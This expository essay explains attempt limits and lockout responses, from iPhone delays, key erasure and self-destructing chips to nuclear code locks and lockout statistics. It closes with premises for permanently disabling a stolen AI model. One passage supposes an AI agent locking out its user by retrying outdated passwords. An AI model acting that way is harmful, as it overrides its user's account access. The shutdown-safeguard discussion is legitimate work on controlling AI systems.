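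Deng, Feldman and colleagues (2017), in *Lemonade from Lemons*, propose putting parts that wear out between the user and the storage key. Their example is a smartphone whose owner logs in at most 50 times a day for five years, or 50 × 365 × 5 = 91,250 uses. Every login attempt has to pass through the parts and wears them equally, whether the password is correct or not. After about that many uses, the parts break and nobody can retrieve the key. Because the wear itself records each attempt, an attacker cannot cut the power before an attempt is counted or roll back a stored number.

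The budget of 91,250 attempts has to cover all the owner's logins, so it is too large to protect a PIN. A thief who steals the phone on the first day could try every four-digit PIN nine times over, or 9% of all six-digit PINs. Deng and colleagues assume passwords of at least eight characters. If the password were eight random lowercase letters, the thief would have about a 1 in 2.3 million chance of guessing it. They consider the attacker's chance negligible even against professional password cracking. That seems optimistic for passwords that people choose, unless a blocklist excludes popular ones such as "password", which meets the eight-character minimum.

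Making the hardware fail on time is harder. It uses nanoelectromechanical switches, microscopic moving contacts whose lifetimes vary widely. A switch that breaks early locks out the owner, and one that lasts too long gives the thief extra guesses. Deng and colleagues reduce the uncertainty with redundancy, including secret sharing, which splits a key into n pieces so that any k of them can rebuild it and fewer than k reveal nothing. If each piece sits behind its own switch, the key can no longer be rebuilt once fewer than k switches still work. That moment is much easier to predict than the failure of a single switch because differences in lifetime average out across many switches. If the switches fail independently, using a hundred times as many makes the range of likely failure times about ten times narrower.

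For one of the three applications Deng and colleagues describe, a connection with a limited number of uses, redundant encoding reduces the number of switches from 4 billion to about 0.8 million. An owner who needs more than 50 logins a day could have several sets of switches and re-encrypt the storage when changing sets. These numbers come from calculations that compare the designs' area, energy use and delay. The researchers do not report building a device.

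### Storage that reading destroys

*Unclonable Polymers and Their Cryptographic Applications*, a paper by Almashaqbeh, Canetti and colleagues presented at the Eurocrypt conference in 2022, explains that software alone can't limit a program to a fixed number of runs or a password-protected file to ten guesses, because anyone can copy it and start again from a fresh copy. Some part of the system has to be impossible to copy, and the paper proposes using proteins for that part.

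A protein is a chain of amino acids whose order can encode a message. DNA can also store data, but laboratories can copy it easily, so a thief could make as many samples as needed. Nobody knows how to copy a protein from a small sample without already knowing its sequence. Mass spectrometry, the main practical way to read a protein, breaks it into fragments.

To store a secret, the sender makes a protein that contains the message, attaches a short tag to it, and mixes it with many decoy proteins that carry other tags. The password determines the tag, and each tag has an antibody that binds to it. Someone who knows the password can use the right antibody to pull the message out of the mixture and read it. A thief has to guess an antibody and read whatever it pulls out. Each try uses up part of the sample, so after enough tries there is too little left to read.

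The proposed vial contains enough protein for an ordinary user to read once. An attacker with better equipment might get several readings from it, so the designers have to base the limit on the best equipment an attacker could have. With n readings and N equally likely passwords, the attacker's chance of finding the right one is again about n/N.

Biology also introduces errors that an electronic counter doesn't have. The right antibody sometimes fails to retrieve the message, so the sender can supply several vials. A wrong but similar antibody sometimes succeeds. Splitting the message across many vials would normally force an attacker to get lucky many times, but here a success with one vial would give away the password for all of them. Almashaqbeh and colleagues instead chain the vials together, so that the attacker has to open them in sequence.

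The vault is provably secure if the vials behave as its model assumes. It is a conjecture that real proteins behave this way, and the laboratory experiments are left to a later paper. So far the vault exists only as a model, like the switches that wear out.

They also mention a larger aim of releasing a valuable program, such as a trained machine-learning model, that people can run only a limited number of times. A vial can hold only short messages, so the program would stay on an ordinary computer and the proteins would supply secret strings needed for each run. This requires program obfuscation, a cryptographic method of scrambling a program so that people can run it but learn nothing else from it. Without it, someone could read one set of strings, take the program apart and run it as often as they liked.

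## What happens when the limit is reached

Once a device or server has a count that an attacker can't lower, its designer has to decide what happens when the count reaches the limit. The mildest response makes the rightful user wait a minute, and the most severe destroys the hardware.

| Response | What the system does | Who can undo it | Cost to the rightful user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Forces a wait before the next attempt, usually a longer one after each failure | Nobody needs to | Minutes or hours |
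| Timed lockout | Refuses every attempt, right or wrong, for a fixed period | It ends by itself, and an administrator can sometimes end it sooner | The rest of the period |
| Lockout until an administrator acts | Refuses every attempt until someone with authority restores access | A bank, an IT department or a network operator | Proving who they are and waiting for help |
| Disablement of the credential | Stops accepting that password, card or code generator for good | Nobody revives it, but the provider can register a new one | Getting into the account another way, or waiting for a new card |
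| Key erasure | Deletes the key to the encrypted data | Only someone with another copy of the key | All the data, unless a backup exists |
| Physical destruction | Breaks the hardware | Usually nobody, though the maker may be able to rebuild it | New hardware, and anything stored only in the old |

Key erasure and physical destruction are forms of self-destruct, which means any automatic response that is irreversible.

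Throttling and timed lockout inconvenience the user little because they end by themselves, but this also lets an attacker keep guessing. The TPM in a Windows PC, for example, never completely stops a patient thief. A lockout that only an administrator can lift stops the guessing, although an attacker may be able to trick the administrator into lifting it.

Many systems use several of these responses in turn. A mobile phone's SIM card locks after a few wrong PINs, and the customer must then enter a second code, the PUK, which the network operator can supply. Ten wrong PUKs in a row block the card permanently. The customer then needs a new card but loses little, because the operator can move the phone number to it.

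A response counts as permanent disablement if the person holding the device can't undo it. The manufacturer or issuer may still be able to, which can make a large difference to the cost.

### Apple's delays and erasure

According to Apple's *Passcodes and passwords*, an iPhone imposes no delay after the first three wrong passcodes. The wait is then 1 minute after the fourth, 5 minutes after the fifth, 15 minutes after the sixth, 1 hour after the seventh, 3 hours after the eighth and 8 hours after the ninth. Restarting the phone during a wait starts that wait from the beginning. After the tenth failure, the phone is disabled and the owner has to connect it to a Mac or PC, which normally means erasing it and restoring a backup.

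The waits add up to 12 hours and 21 minutes. A thief who starts at eight in the evening can make the tenth guess by half past eight the next morning. The delays mainly give the owner time to notice that the phone is missing and erase it remotely. They don't reduce the number of guesses, so the thief can still try the ten most popular PINs.

The delays do even less against the flatmate who picks up the phone every night. Eight guesses require 81 minutes of waiting, and the three-hour wait after the eighth is over before morning. A ninth guess would lock the phone for eight hours, which the owner would probably notice. A careful flatmate therefore makes eight guesses a night instead of nine, and needs 13 nights instead of 12 to try the 100 most popular PINs.

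The phone also slows down every attempt, including the first. Apple deliberately makes the calculation that turns a passcode into a key slow enough that each attempt takes about 80 milliseconds. An owner doesn't notice this, but it limits a thief who finds a way around the counter and the delays and can guess on the phone at full speed. Trying every four-digit passcode would then take 13 minutes, every six-digit passcode 22 hours, and every six-character passcode of lowercase letters and digits more than five and a half years.

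Owners can turn on a setting called Erase Data, which removes all content and settings from the phone after ten consecutive wrong passcodes. An employer that manages its staff's phones can require the setting and choose a lower limit. An owner whose phone is erased by mistake can restore a recent backup in an hour or two, but without one loses every photo stored only on the phone.

Entering the same wrong passcode several times in a row counts as one failed attempt towards this limit. An owner who is sure an old passcode still works can type it five times and use only one attempt. This doesn't help a thief, who learns nothing by repeating a guess.

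#### The Mac's successive allowances

A Mac allows more attempts, but running out of them is worse for the owner. After startup, the owner has up to ten attempts at the login window. If they all fail, the owner can restart the Mac into its recovery system and try ten more times. After that, there are ten attempts for each way of recovering the encrypted disk, of which there can be three: iCloud recovery, a personal recovery key, and a key held by an employer or school. Once all the attempts are used, the Secure Enclave stops processing requests to check the password or decrypt the disk, and the data is unrecoverable.

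That makes at most 50 attempts, of which only 20 are at the password. A recovery key is a long random string, so ten guesses at it give a thief almost no chance. An owner who has forgotten the password but finds the recovery key needs only one attempt. The extra 30 attempts therefore help the owner far more than the thief. The escalating delays also apply in the recovery system and to the recovery keys. If each group of ten attempts has its own full set of delays, using all 50 takes more than two and a half days.

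These limits don't apply while a user is logged in. Apple made this exception because malicious software running on the Mac could otherwise enter wrong passwords until the data was lost. The limits return when the Mac restarts.

### Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered PALs for American nuclear weapons in Europe. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter, hundreds of these weapons were in allied countries such as Greece and Turkey, guarded by token American forces, and nothing physical would have prevented someone from seizing them in a crisis. The lock therefore had to work against people who had the weapon and time to experiment with it.

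The early locks had short codes. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) lists five categories of PAL and shows when the limit on attempts arrived:

- Category A had a four-digit code, with no limit listed.
- Category B also had a four-digit code. A later version allowed a limited number of tries and then locked until someone reset it.
- Category C had a single six-digit code, with limited tries followed by lockout.
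- Category D had several valid six-digit codes, with limited tries followed by lockout.
- Category F had several valid 12-digit codes, with limited tries followed by lockout.

Without a limit, someone entering one code every ten seconds could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in 28 hours. The public accounts do not include the number of tries that the later locks allowed. Category D could hold six unlock codes at once, and guessing was easier because any of them would permit arming. If the limit was ten tries, an intruder's chance of success was about 6 × 10/1,000,000, or 0.006%. With a 12-digit lock, ten tries would have only a 1 in 17 billion chance, even with six valid codes. Twelve digits may also be about as many as people can handle, since the American weapons laboratories found that longer passwords were unusable in battlefield conditions.

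Peter Stein and Peter Feaver described the most severe version of the lockout in their 1987 book *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*. They wrote that too many false codes made a weapon with a Category D or F lock permanently inoperative, and it then had to go back to the weapons plant for reassembly. An attempt to bypass the lock had the same effect. The damage was permanent for a thief, or for an allied army that had taken the weapon from its guards, because they had no means of repairing it. The United States could rebuild the weapon after transporting it securely to the plant.

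The United States could do without one weapon for a while because it had thousands. A lockout would have done much more harm in a war, when there might be no time to send the weapon back. American commanders resisted PALs for years, partly because they feared that a malfunction would disable warheads when they needed them.

Much about PALs is still classified, and public accounts differ on the details. The Nuclear Weapon Archive mentions only a lockout for Categories C, D and F, while other accounts say that Category C also disables the bomb. Accounts also differ on how much protection the locks give. Stein and Feaver reported a belief that even someone with the weapon's drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate it without the code. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) claims only that PALs "delay" unauthorized people from detonating a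 weapon. The more cautious claim seems safer to rely on, because a disabled weapon still contains nuclear material that a capable government could eventually put into a weapon of its own.

A nuclear weapon can also be disabled for reasons other than wrong codes. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, describes two systems for this, neither of which is on every weapon. Command disablement lets a person deliberately make essential components useless without an explosion. Guards who are about to be overrun can use it before an intruder has entered any code. An active protection system is a tamper response that detects attempts to reach critical components and automatically damages or destroys those components.

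### A lock against accidents

A nuclear weapon also contains a lock that shuts after a single wrong input, even though the lock's code is usually not secret. The lock is a switch called a stronglink, which lets electrical power reach the parts that set off the weapon only after it receives a particular pattern of pulses. This pattern, known as the unique signal, indicates that a person intends to use the weapon. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1993) explains how engineers at Sandia National Laboratories designed the signal so that a fire or a plane crash would be extremely unlikely to produce it.

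The pattern is a sequence of two kinds of event, A and B. The stronglink receives one event at a time and compares it with the correct pattern, which is typically stored in the shape of steel teeth. A correct event moves the mechanism forward one position, while a wrong event locks it in a safe condition. Spray and Cooper's example patterns have 24 events. If A and B were equally likely at every step, the chance of producing the correct pattern by accident would be 1/2²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million.

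However, damaged equipment doesn't produce As and Bs with equal probability. If the pattern were 23 As followed by one B, and a damaged circuit produced A with probability 23/24, the chance of an accidental match would be (23/24)²³ × 1/24, or about 1 in 64. Spray and Cooper therefore recommend equal numbers of As and Bs. With 12 of each, the chance can't exceed about 1 in 17 million, however often the circuit produces A, provided each event is independent of the one before.

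That condition can fail too, because a live wire swinging between two others might produce A, B, A, B and so on, which would match an alternating pattern every time. The pattern should therefore also contain the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB as equally often as possible.

The stronglink is a safety mechanism designed to prevent accidents, whereas a PAL is a security mechanism designed to stop intruders. The unique signal can therefore be fixed and unclassified, since secrecy doesn't help against accidents such as lightning strikes. A thief could look up the pattern, so the signal adds little protection against theft. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes the American rule that a warhead may detonate only if three conditions hold: authorization, the right environment, and intent. The PAL code provides the authorization, the unique signal communicates the intent, and sensors check the environment,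 for example by measuring a missile's acceleration in flight.

The two mechanisms also need different limits. A soldier under pressure may mistype a PAL code, so a PAL has to tolerate some errors. The unique signal comes from equipment, which doesn't make such mistakes when it is working, so one wrong event is good evidence that something is broken. Some older unique-signal devices could be reset and tried again, so their designers used a pattern of 47 events instead of 24 to keep the risk low over several attempts.

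Nuclear weapons also have an irreversible safety response that involves no code. The Department of Defense describes "weaklinks", parts that are needed for detonation but fail early in a fire or crash. A fire hot enough to defeat the stronglink should already have destroyed a weaklink, leaving the weapon unable to detonate.

### Erasing the key

Deleting the key to encrypted data is normally as good as destroying the data. A thief who has the encrypted disk, or a copy of it, can read it only by guessing the key, which is hopeless if the key is long and random.

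Erasing a key is also much faster than wiping a disk. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, which a chip can overwrite almost instantly. Overwriting a one-terabyte disk at 500 megabytes a second takes over half an hour, and a thief can stop it by cutting the power.

Erasing the key does not protect the data if a decrypted copy exists elsewhere. The owner may have emailed a file or uploaded it to a service that stores it unencrypted. A thief may also have copied the files while the owner was logged in, before anyone entered a wrong password.

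The other exception is a second copy of the key. Owners often keep one so that losing the original is only an inconvenience. When banks' security modules erased their keys during maintenance, the banks could carry on because staff had copies to reload. But a thief who finds the copy can read the data too, so it needs as much protection as the original. *Tamper Resistance* recounts that banks split such keys into parts for different departments to keep in separate safes, but that managers often handed all the parts to the maintenance engineer to save trouble. Some bank branches kept the paper master keys for a cash machine in the correspondence file, where any member of staff could look them up.

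Memory can also retain traces of a key after it has been erased. One security module had stored the same master keys for some years, which left a lasting trace in its memory chips. When the power came on, about 90% of the relevant bits returned to their old values. In an older 56-bit key, that would leave about six wrong bits, and a modern PC could test all of the roughly 32 million possible combinations in less than a second. Similarly, in 2005 Sergei Skorobogatov found a way to recover data from the flash memory of some small processors after several erasures. A designer who relies on key erasure therefore has to check that the erased keys can't be recovered.

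### Hardware that destroys itself

Armies and navies have long destroyed secret keys by physical means. Navies weighted their codebooks so they would sink when sailors threw them overboard, and the Russians printed code sheets on a material that burned furiously. These methods worked only if someone had time to act, and enemies often captured keys in surprise attacks. Designers therefore began to automate the destruction, first with cipher machines that erased their settings when someone opened the case. According to *Tamper Resistance*, some military devices now seal memory chips in steel cans with thermite, a mixture that burns at very high temperature. Designers size the charge to destroy the chip without letting gas escape from the can.

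A newer approach uses the chip's own electricity to damage the circuit that generates its key. This circuit, called a physical unclonable function (PUF), derives the key from tiny, random manufacturing differences between transistors, so each chip produces its own key. The chip generates the key when needed instead of storing it. Since there is no stored key to overwrite, making the key permanently unavailable requires damaging the circuit.

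Hunt-Schroeder, Lin-Butler and colleagues (2024), in *3nm Physical Unclonable Function with Multi-Mode Self-Destruction and 3.48×10⁻⁵ Bit Error Rate*, presented such a circuit at a leading chip-design conference. The "3nm" refers to a recent generation of chip manufacturing. The error rate in the title is about one wrong bit in 29,000, so slightly under 1% of readings of a 256-bit key would contain an error before any correction. Reliability matters because a wrong key would lock out the rightful user, just as a forgotten password would.

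Harper's *Researchers reveal chips that commit 'circuit suicide'* describes two ways the test chip can destroy the circuit, both using an unusually high voltage. One causes electromigration, in which the current pushes metal atoms out of place until gaps form in the wiring. The other applies 2.5 volts to transistors designed for less than 1 volt, so their insulation breaks down and they short-circuit.

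In his 2025 dissertation, *Enhancing Chip Security With Physical Unclonable Functions And Self-Destruction*, Hunt-Schroeder proposes using both effects at once, and calls this the first self-destructing PUF demonstrated in silicon. The damage irreversibly corrupts the key and blocks later attempts to authenticate with it. He suggests using it to respond to tampering, defend against counterfeit chips, and retire old chips safely. Unlike a disabled warhead, such a chip can't realistically go back to the factory for repair. The owner needs a new chip with a different key, and any data that only the old key could decrypt is lost.

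To use the circuit as a response to wrong passwords, a designer would still need a protected counter to trigger the destruction. The method also needs electricity at the moment of attack. A key in battery-powered memory normally fades when someone cuts the power, but a PUF stays intact in an unpowered chip. An attacker who disconnects the chip first could therefore examine it under a microscope without triggering the destruction. Researchers have reportedly cloned one common type of PUF with an electron microscope, which prompted Hunt-Schroeder to develop the self-destructing version.

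## When the rightful user is locked out

A lock can't always open for its owner and also keep everyone else out, because owners also get their codes wrong. A lower limit on failed attempts, or a harsher response to reaching it, stops more thieves but also shuts out more owners.

Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, since they must work within minutes of a valid order and never without one. A Columbia University history of permissive action links, the code locks on US nuclear weapons, reports that the "secret unlock code" at US missile silos was 00000000. The public evidence for this is mainly the account of Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, who wrote that commanders feared a code would delay a launch in wartime. The Air Force has denied that a code of eight zeros ever enabled a Minuteman.

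If Blair was right, the launch crew could always open the lock, so it gave no protection against them. An attempt limit would not have helped, because they would have entered the correct code on the first try.

The armed forces also found less drastic ways to keep code locks from blocking authorized use. B-1 bombers on alert took off with their weapons already unlocked, and a separate device blocked release until an authorization code arrived. Most Navy weapons had no code locks at sea, where there was little risk of capture and contact with submarines was unreliable. Launching a submarine's missiles instead took several keys and the participation of most of the crew.

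### Slips and forgotten secrets

A false lockout is one that the rightful user triggers by honest mistakes. Some users mistype a secret they know, while others have forgotten it, and an attempt limit affects these two groups very differently.

If people mistype a passcode 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of ten mistakes in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If 10,000 people each unlocked a phone 50 times a day for five years, the chance that any of them would reach a limit of ten is less than 1 in 10,000. With a limit of three, the chance of a lockout is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000 per login. Someone who logs in once a day would have about a 4.5% chance of a lockout each year, so 10,000 such people would have about 450 lockouts a year.

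Someone who has forgotten the secret fails every time. If one user in 500 has forgotten it and keeps trying, about 20 of 10,000 devices will lock, whether the limit is ten attempts or a hundred. If the devices erase their keys at the limit, about 20 people lose their data.

A higher limit helps people who only partly remember their password. *DALock* (Blocki and Zhang, 2020) describes a user who built a password from a sentence about himself. He remembers the sentence but not whether he abbreviated his name, which letters he capitalised, or whether he ended with an exclamation mark. Three attempts are too few to work through the variants, but ten might be enough.

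The best-known victim of a destructive limit is Stefan Thomas, a programmer in San Francisco. Newspapers reported in 2021 that he had lost the paper with the password to an encrypted USB drive and had used eight of the ten guesses it allowed before making its contents permanently unreadable. The drive held the keys to about 7,000 bitcoin, then worth more than $200 million. He could stop because he knew how many guesses remained. An owner who doesn't know this may use the last guess on a hunch, so a device with a destructive limit should display the number left.

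### How often people fail to log in

Researchers rarely get to measure real logins because the data is sensitive. Bohuk, Islam and colleagues had to build special software to safely monitor 34 million login requests at two universities for *The Sticky Problem of Measuring Passwords* (2022). Much of the evidence on lockout comes from a few older studies.

Brostoff and Sasse (2003), in *Ten Strikes and You're Out*, analysed ten weeks of logs from 386 users of a system without the usual limit on login attempts, so they could see what people did after a third failure. Only 10% of attempts failed. From the logs, they predicted that raising the limit from three to ten would cut requests for password reminders by up to 44%, but they did not compare groups of users with different limits.

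According to *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020), Brostoff and Sasse also found that a three-strike rule unfairly locks out 31% of users. This is much higher than it would be if mistakes were independent. At a 10% failure rate, three failures in a row would then happen in one login out of 1,000. If the 31% covers the same ten weeks, users would have had to log in about 370 times each to produce that figure, or about seven times every working day. It seems more likely that the same people fail repeatedly because they misremember the password.

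In *pASSWORD tYPOS and How to Correct Them Securely*, Chatterjee, Athalye and colleagues (2016) first studied typing alone, paying 4,362 online workers to copy passwords from a leaked list, with each character appearing as a dot. The workers got 4.5% of 97,632 entries wrong and corrected mistakes in another 8.2% before submitting. On touchscreens, the error rate was 9.0%. If mistakes were independent, the chance of three in a row would be about 1 in 11,000 at the overall rate and 1 in 1,400 at the touchscreen rate. People probably type their own passwords more accurately than ones they are copying. An earlier study of 56 students, who typed passwords they had chosen, found typos in 2.2% of entries.

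This study also shows why the assumption that attempts are independent fails. Many workers left caps lock on through a long run of entries. Someone who does this at a login screen can fail ten times in a row despite pressing the right keys each time.

The researchers then measured real logins at Dropbox, a file-storage service, for 24 hours. When a password failed, Dropbox's servers checked whether a simple correction would have made it work, but still refused the login. Five corrections, such as changing the case of the first letter or removing an extra character at the end, would have fixed 9.3% of the failures. In a second 24-hour period, 3% of everyone who tried to log in never succeeded, even though one of the three most common corrections would have fixed at least one of their attempts. Some of the failures may have come from attackers, in which case typos account for more than 9.3%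 of honest users' failures.

Blocki and Zhang simulated a million users over 180 days, with logins ranging from about twice a day to once a month. Each attempt had a 7.5% chance of being a mistake, based on earlier studies of typing errors. A limit of three failed attempts locked about 4% of accounts that nobody was attacking, and a limit of ten locked almost none. These results are close to what we would expect if mistakes were independent. The chance of three in a row would then be 0.075³, or about 1 in 2,400, so a daily user would have a 7% chance of a lockout in 180 days and a weekly user about 1%.

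The simulation leaves out people who have completely forgotten their password, because they would need a reset under any limit. That is reasonable for a website, where a reset may take one email, but it would be a serious omission for a device that erases its key after ten failures, because owners who forget their password would lose their data.

This evidence suggests that three attempts are too few for passwords. *You Have Three Tries Before Lockout*, which simulated both password habits and attacks in an organisation, also concluded that three might well be too strict. None of the studies shows how many people would eventually reach a limit of ten on a device with no reset.

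### Malicious lockout

In a malicious lockout, someone deliberately enters wrong guesses to shut out the rightful user. Willison (2004) points out in *Defending web applications against dictionary attacks* that a stranger can lock an account knowing only its username. A bidder in an online auction could lock out a rival just before the close. The verifier can't prevent this by judging the guesses more carefully, because a saboteur's wrong guess looks the same as an owner's mistake.

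CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, which reproduces NIST's control for failed logons, explains that most automatic lockouts are temporary because of the potential for denial of service, an attack that stops people from using a system. The control also lists milder responses, such as delaying the next attempt, accepting logins only from certain network addresses, offering limited functions, or requiring a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. CAPTCHAs have become a weak barrier because attackers can pay people to solve them and software increasingly solves them too.

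A temporary lockout limits the damage but doesn't prevent the attack. Suppose a service locks an account for 15 minutes after three failed logins. An attacker can keep one account locked all day with 288 requests. Keeping 10,000 accounts locked takes about 33 requests a second, which one computer can easily send. When the attacker stops, everyone can log in again within 15 minutes. If three failures disabled an account permanently, the attacker could disable all 10,000 with 30,000 requests, which would take about 15 minutes at the same rate.

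A limit of 100 failed attempts, the maximum in NIST's guidelines, slows the attack. Disabling 10,000 passwords would take a million requests, or a little over eight hours at 33 a second. The operator would have more time to notice and block the source, but each user whose password was disabled would have to register a new one. Many genuine lockouts would also help an impostor who calls the help desk claiming to be a victim.

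Many websites have avoided locking out rightful users by never locking accounts. *AdaptAuth* (2025) cites an older survey by Bonneau and Preibusch that found 126 of 150 sites still allowed a login after 100 failed attempts. Those sites were safe from malicious lockout but gave password guessers at least 100 tries.

To sabotage a phone or laptop, someone normally has to hold the device. An iPhone's escalating delays then protect the owner as well as the data. Entering ten different wrong passcodes takes more than 12 hours, so a jealous partner or a curious child can't erase the phone in a few minutes. Malicious software on a computer doesn't need physical access, which is why Apple lifts a Mac's attempt limit once the user has logged in. The software can then guess the login password without running out of attempts. This is usually a good tradeoff because the disk is already unlocked and the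 software may be able to read the files without the password, but it is a worse one if the owner uses the same password elsewhere.

#### Software that keeps retrying

A program can lock out its own user even when no one is attacking the account. Suppose someone changes their email password but forgets to update an old tablet, which still checks for mail every five minutes with the old password. The tablet would reach a limit of ten failed attempts within an hour and a limit of 100 in a little over eight hours, unless the owner logged in successfully in the meantime and reset the count. Blocki and Zhang mention this problem but do not include such devices in their simulation.

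An AI agent that logs in on a person's behalf could also lock that person out by using an outdated password. If it then tried other passwords it has stored, it would use up the allowed attempts faster than a program that repeats the same one. A sensible agent would stop after the first rejection and ask its user.

### Remedies and what they give an attacker

Some false lockouts can be prevented without weakening security. After the Dropbox study, the company added a caps lock warning to its login page, and preliminary results suggested that it cut caps lock errors by about 75%. NIST also recommends letting people see the password as they type it, which helps with other typos but lets anyone looking over their shoulder read it.

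#### Accepting small mistakes

A verifier can also accept certain typos. NIST allows it to ignore spaces at the start or end of a password and the case of the first letter, as long as the password remains long and complex enough. If a site tries three corrections to every wrong password, each guess can test up to four passwords, so ten guesses can test up to 40.

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that correcting typos in passwords doesn't have to help someone guessing online. The verifier can skip a correction whenever it would let one guess test several popular passwords. Such cases are rare, so most of the rightful users' typos are still corrected. The proof assumes the verifier knows exactly how popular every password is, which no website does. In simulations with realistic estimates, attackers gained almost nothing.

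The proof doesn't cover an attacker who already has a similar password. *A Large-Scale Measurement of Website Login Policies* found 273 sites that accept typos, and it reports that this tolerance makes credential stuffing more effective. In credential stuffing, criminals try passwords stolen from one site on another. If a user's passwords on the two sites differ only in whether the first letter is capitalised, a tolerant verifier accepts the stolen one.

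#### Ignoring repeats

A verifier can safely count repeats of the same wrong guess as one attempt, as an iPhone does. This would keep the owner whose caps lock is on and the owner of the forgotten tablet from being locked out. However, the iPhone ignores only consecutive repeats, so someone who alternates between two old passcodes still uses an attempt each time.

To recognise repeats, the verifier has to store something about past guesses. An honest user's wrong guesses are often near misses or passwords for other accounts, so they are useful to a thief who copies the server's data. Blocki and Zhang suggest encrypting the stored guesses so that only the correct password can unlock them. To recognise an outdated password, the server could instead keep a salted hash of the user's previous password. A thief who steals both the old and current hashes could then attack them offline, and the old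 password may well resemble the new one.

#### Separate counters for known devices

A website can place a cookie, a small file that identifies the browser, on each device where the owner has logged in. It keeps one counter of failed attempts for each known device and one shared counter for all others. A stranger who enters many wrong passwords raises only the shared counter, so the owner can still log in from a known device.

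With a limit of ten on each counter, the stranger still gets only ten guesses. An attacker who steals the laptop, or uses malicious software to copy its cookie, gets ten more. An attacker with access to all five of an owner's devices could make 60 guesses, including the ten on the shared counter. The scheme doesn't help an owner who buys a new phone during an attack, because the new phone uses the shared counter, which the attacker has already filled.

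The designer also has to decide whether a login from a known device should clear the shared counter. If it does, a stranger gets nine or ten new guesses every time the owner logs in. If it doesn't, one burst of wrong guesses keeps new devices out until the counter expires or the owner or an administrator clears it.

#### Counting popular guesses more heavily

Blocki and Zhang's proposal, DALock, uses the fact that attackers guess popular passwords and honest users rarely type them by mistake. It counts wrong guesses, with a limit of ten, and also keeps a score. Each wrong guess raises the score by the estimated share of users who have that password. If 3% of users have one password and 1.7% have another, trying both adds 4.7 percentage points. The account locks when either the count or the score reaches its limit. A correct login clears the count but not the score, so an attacker can't keep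 trying popular passwords between the owner's logins.

The table shows the results of a simulation in which the site also banned the 10,000 most popular passwords.

| Rule | Accounts the attacker opened | Unattacked accounts locked by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Three attempts | 0.09% | 4% |
| Ten attempts | 1% | Almost none |
| DALock | 0.05% | 0.08% |

DALock does better than a limit of three on both measures, but the simulated attacker had no information about individual users. A password based on a victim's dog and birthday is unpopular overall, so someone who knows the victim can try such passwords and barely raise the score.

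DALock also makes malicious lockout easier. Blocki and Zhang set the score's limit at 0.78% or lower in their versions without a banned list. In their Yahoo data, 1.1% of users had the most common password, so guessing it once would lock almost any account. A saboteur would need only one request, compared with ten under the ordinary rule. The scheme is therefore suitable only where a lockout is easy to undo.

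#### Recovery keys

A recovery key, like the one for a Mac's encrypted disk, is the main remedy for people who have forgotten their password, because typo correction and higher attempt limits can't help them. But anyone who finds the key can use it.

The recovery key can easily become the weakest part of the system. Ten guesses at a random six-digit PIN succeed 0.001% of the time. If one thief in 1,000 finds the key in the same bag as the phone, the key adds a risk a hundred times as large. The owner can leave the key with a company or an employer instead, but a thief may then trick the staff into handing it over.

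Splitting the key reduces the risk of both theft and loss. Suppose a single key has a 1% chance of being stolen and a 5% chance of being lost. The owner could instead split it into three pieces, any two of which can rebuild it, and keep them in different places. If each piece faces the same risks independently, a thief has about a 0.03% chance of getting two or more, and the owner has about a 0.7% chance of losing two or more. Pieces in the same house don't face independent risks, since one burglary or fire could affect them all.

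### Weighing the costs

A designer can compare possible responses by estimating what each would cost in a year:

total cost = A × g × B + (F + M) × L

Here A is the number of attacks, g is the chance that an attack succeeds, and B is the cost of a breach. F is the number of false lockouts, M is the number of malicious lockouts, and L is the cost of each lockout. The best response has the lowest total.

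Suppose an employer has 10,000 phones with six-digit PINs that staff chose themselves. Thieves try to get into 100 of the phones each year, and each breach costs $5,000. With no limit on guesses, patient thieves would get into all 100, at a cost of $500,000. The employer sets a limit of ten guesses. Thieves would still get into about 6.5 of the phones, based on the 6.5% success rate in the PIN study by Markert and colleagues. Twenty owners forget their PINs and keep guessing until they reach the limit, and pranks or spite cause five more lockouts.

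In the first case, the IT department can lift a lockout, and each lockout costs $100 in lost time. Thieves trick the department into unlocking two phones a year, which raises the number of breaches to 8.5. The breaches cost $42,500 and the 25 lockouts cost $2,500, for a total of $45,000.

Now suppose the phones erase their keys instead, and each erasure destroys work worth $2,000. Thieves can no longer trick anyone into unlocking a phone, so the remaining 6.5 breaches cost $32,500. But the 25 lockouts cost $50,000, and the total rises to $82,500. Erasure prevents two breaches at an extra cost of $47,500, so it is worthwhile only if a breach costs more than $23,750.

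If good backups reduced the cost of an erasure to $200, the total would be $37,500, and erasure would be the better choice even if a breach cost $5,000.

The same method can help set the limit. In the PIN study, 30 guesses were enough to find the PIN 8.9% of the time, so raising the limit from ten to 30 would add about 2.4 breaches, or $12,000 a year. If an erasure costs $2,000, the higher limit pays only if it saves at least six owners from losing their data. Some of the 20 forgetful owners might remember their PIN within 20 more guesses, but six seems optimistic. If the penalty is instead a lockout that costs $100 to lift, the higher limit would have to prevent 120 lockouts to break even, and there are only 25.

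These totals apply only if a saboteur has to pick up each phone. If there were also a 1% chance each year of somebody triggering the limit on all 10,000 over a network, there would be an average of 100 more malicious lockouts a year. The total for the reversible lockout would rise by $10,000, and the total for erasure without backups by $200,000. Erasure would then be worthwhile only if a breach cost more than $118,750. That figure does not fully reflect the danger, because a single attack would cause a loss of $20 million. An employer that could not survive such a loss should not use erasure without backups on devices that accept guesses over a network.

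## The argument for permanent shutdown as an AI safeguard

The more a breach would cost, the easier it is to justify a harsh response to failed attempts. A thief who gets into a phone harms its owner and perhaps an employer, while a thief who gets a dangerous AI model could harm many people. The case for permanently disabling such a model after too many wrong codes rests on five premises:

1. The attacker has to guess a secret, and has to submit every guess to a verifier that counts failures.
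2. An attacker with unlimited guesses would eventually succeed.
3. The attacker can't reset or lower the count.
4. The shutdown covers every copy of the model that the attacker could use.
5. Losing the system costs less than the breaches this prevents, even after counting the shutdowns that honest mistakes and sabotage cause.

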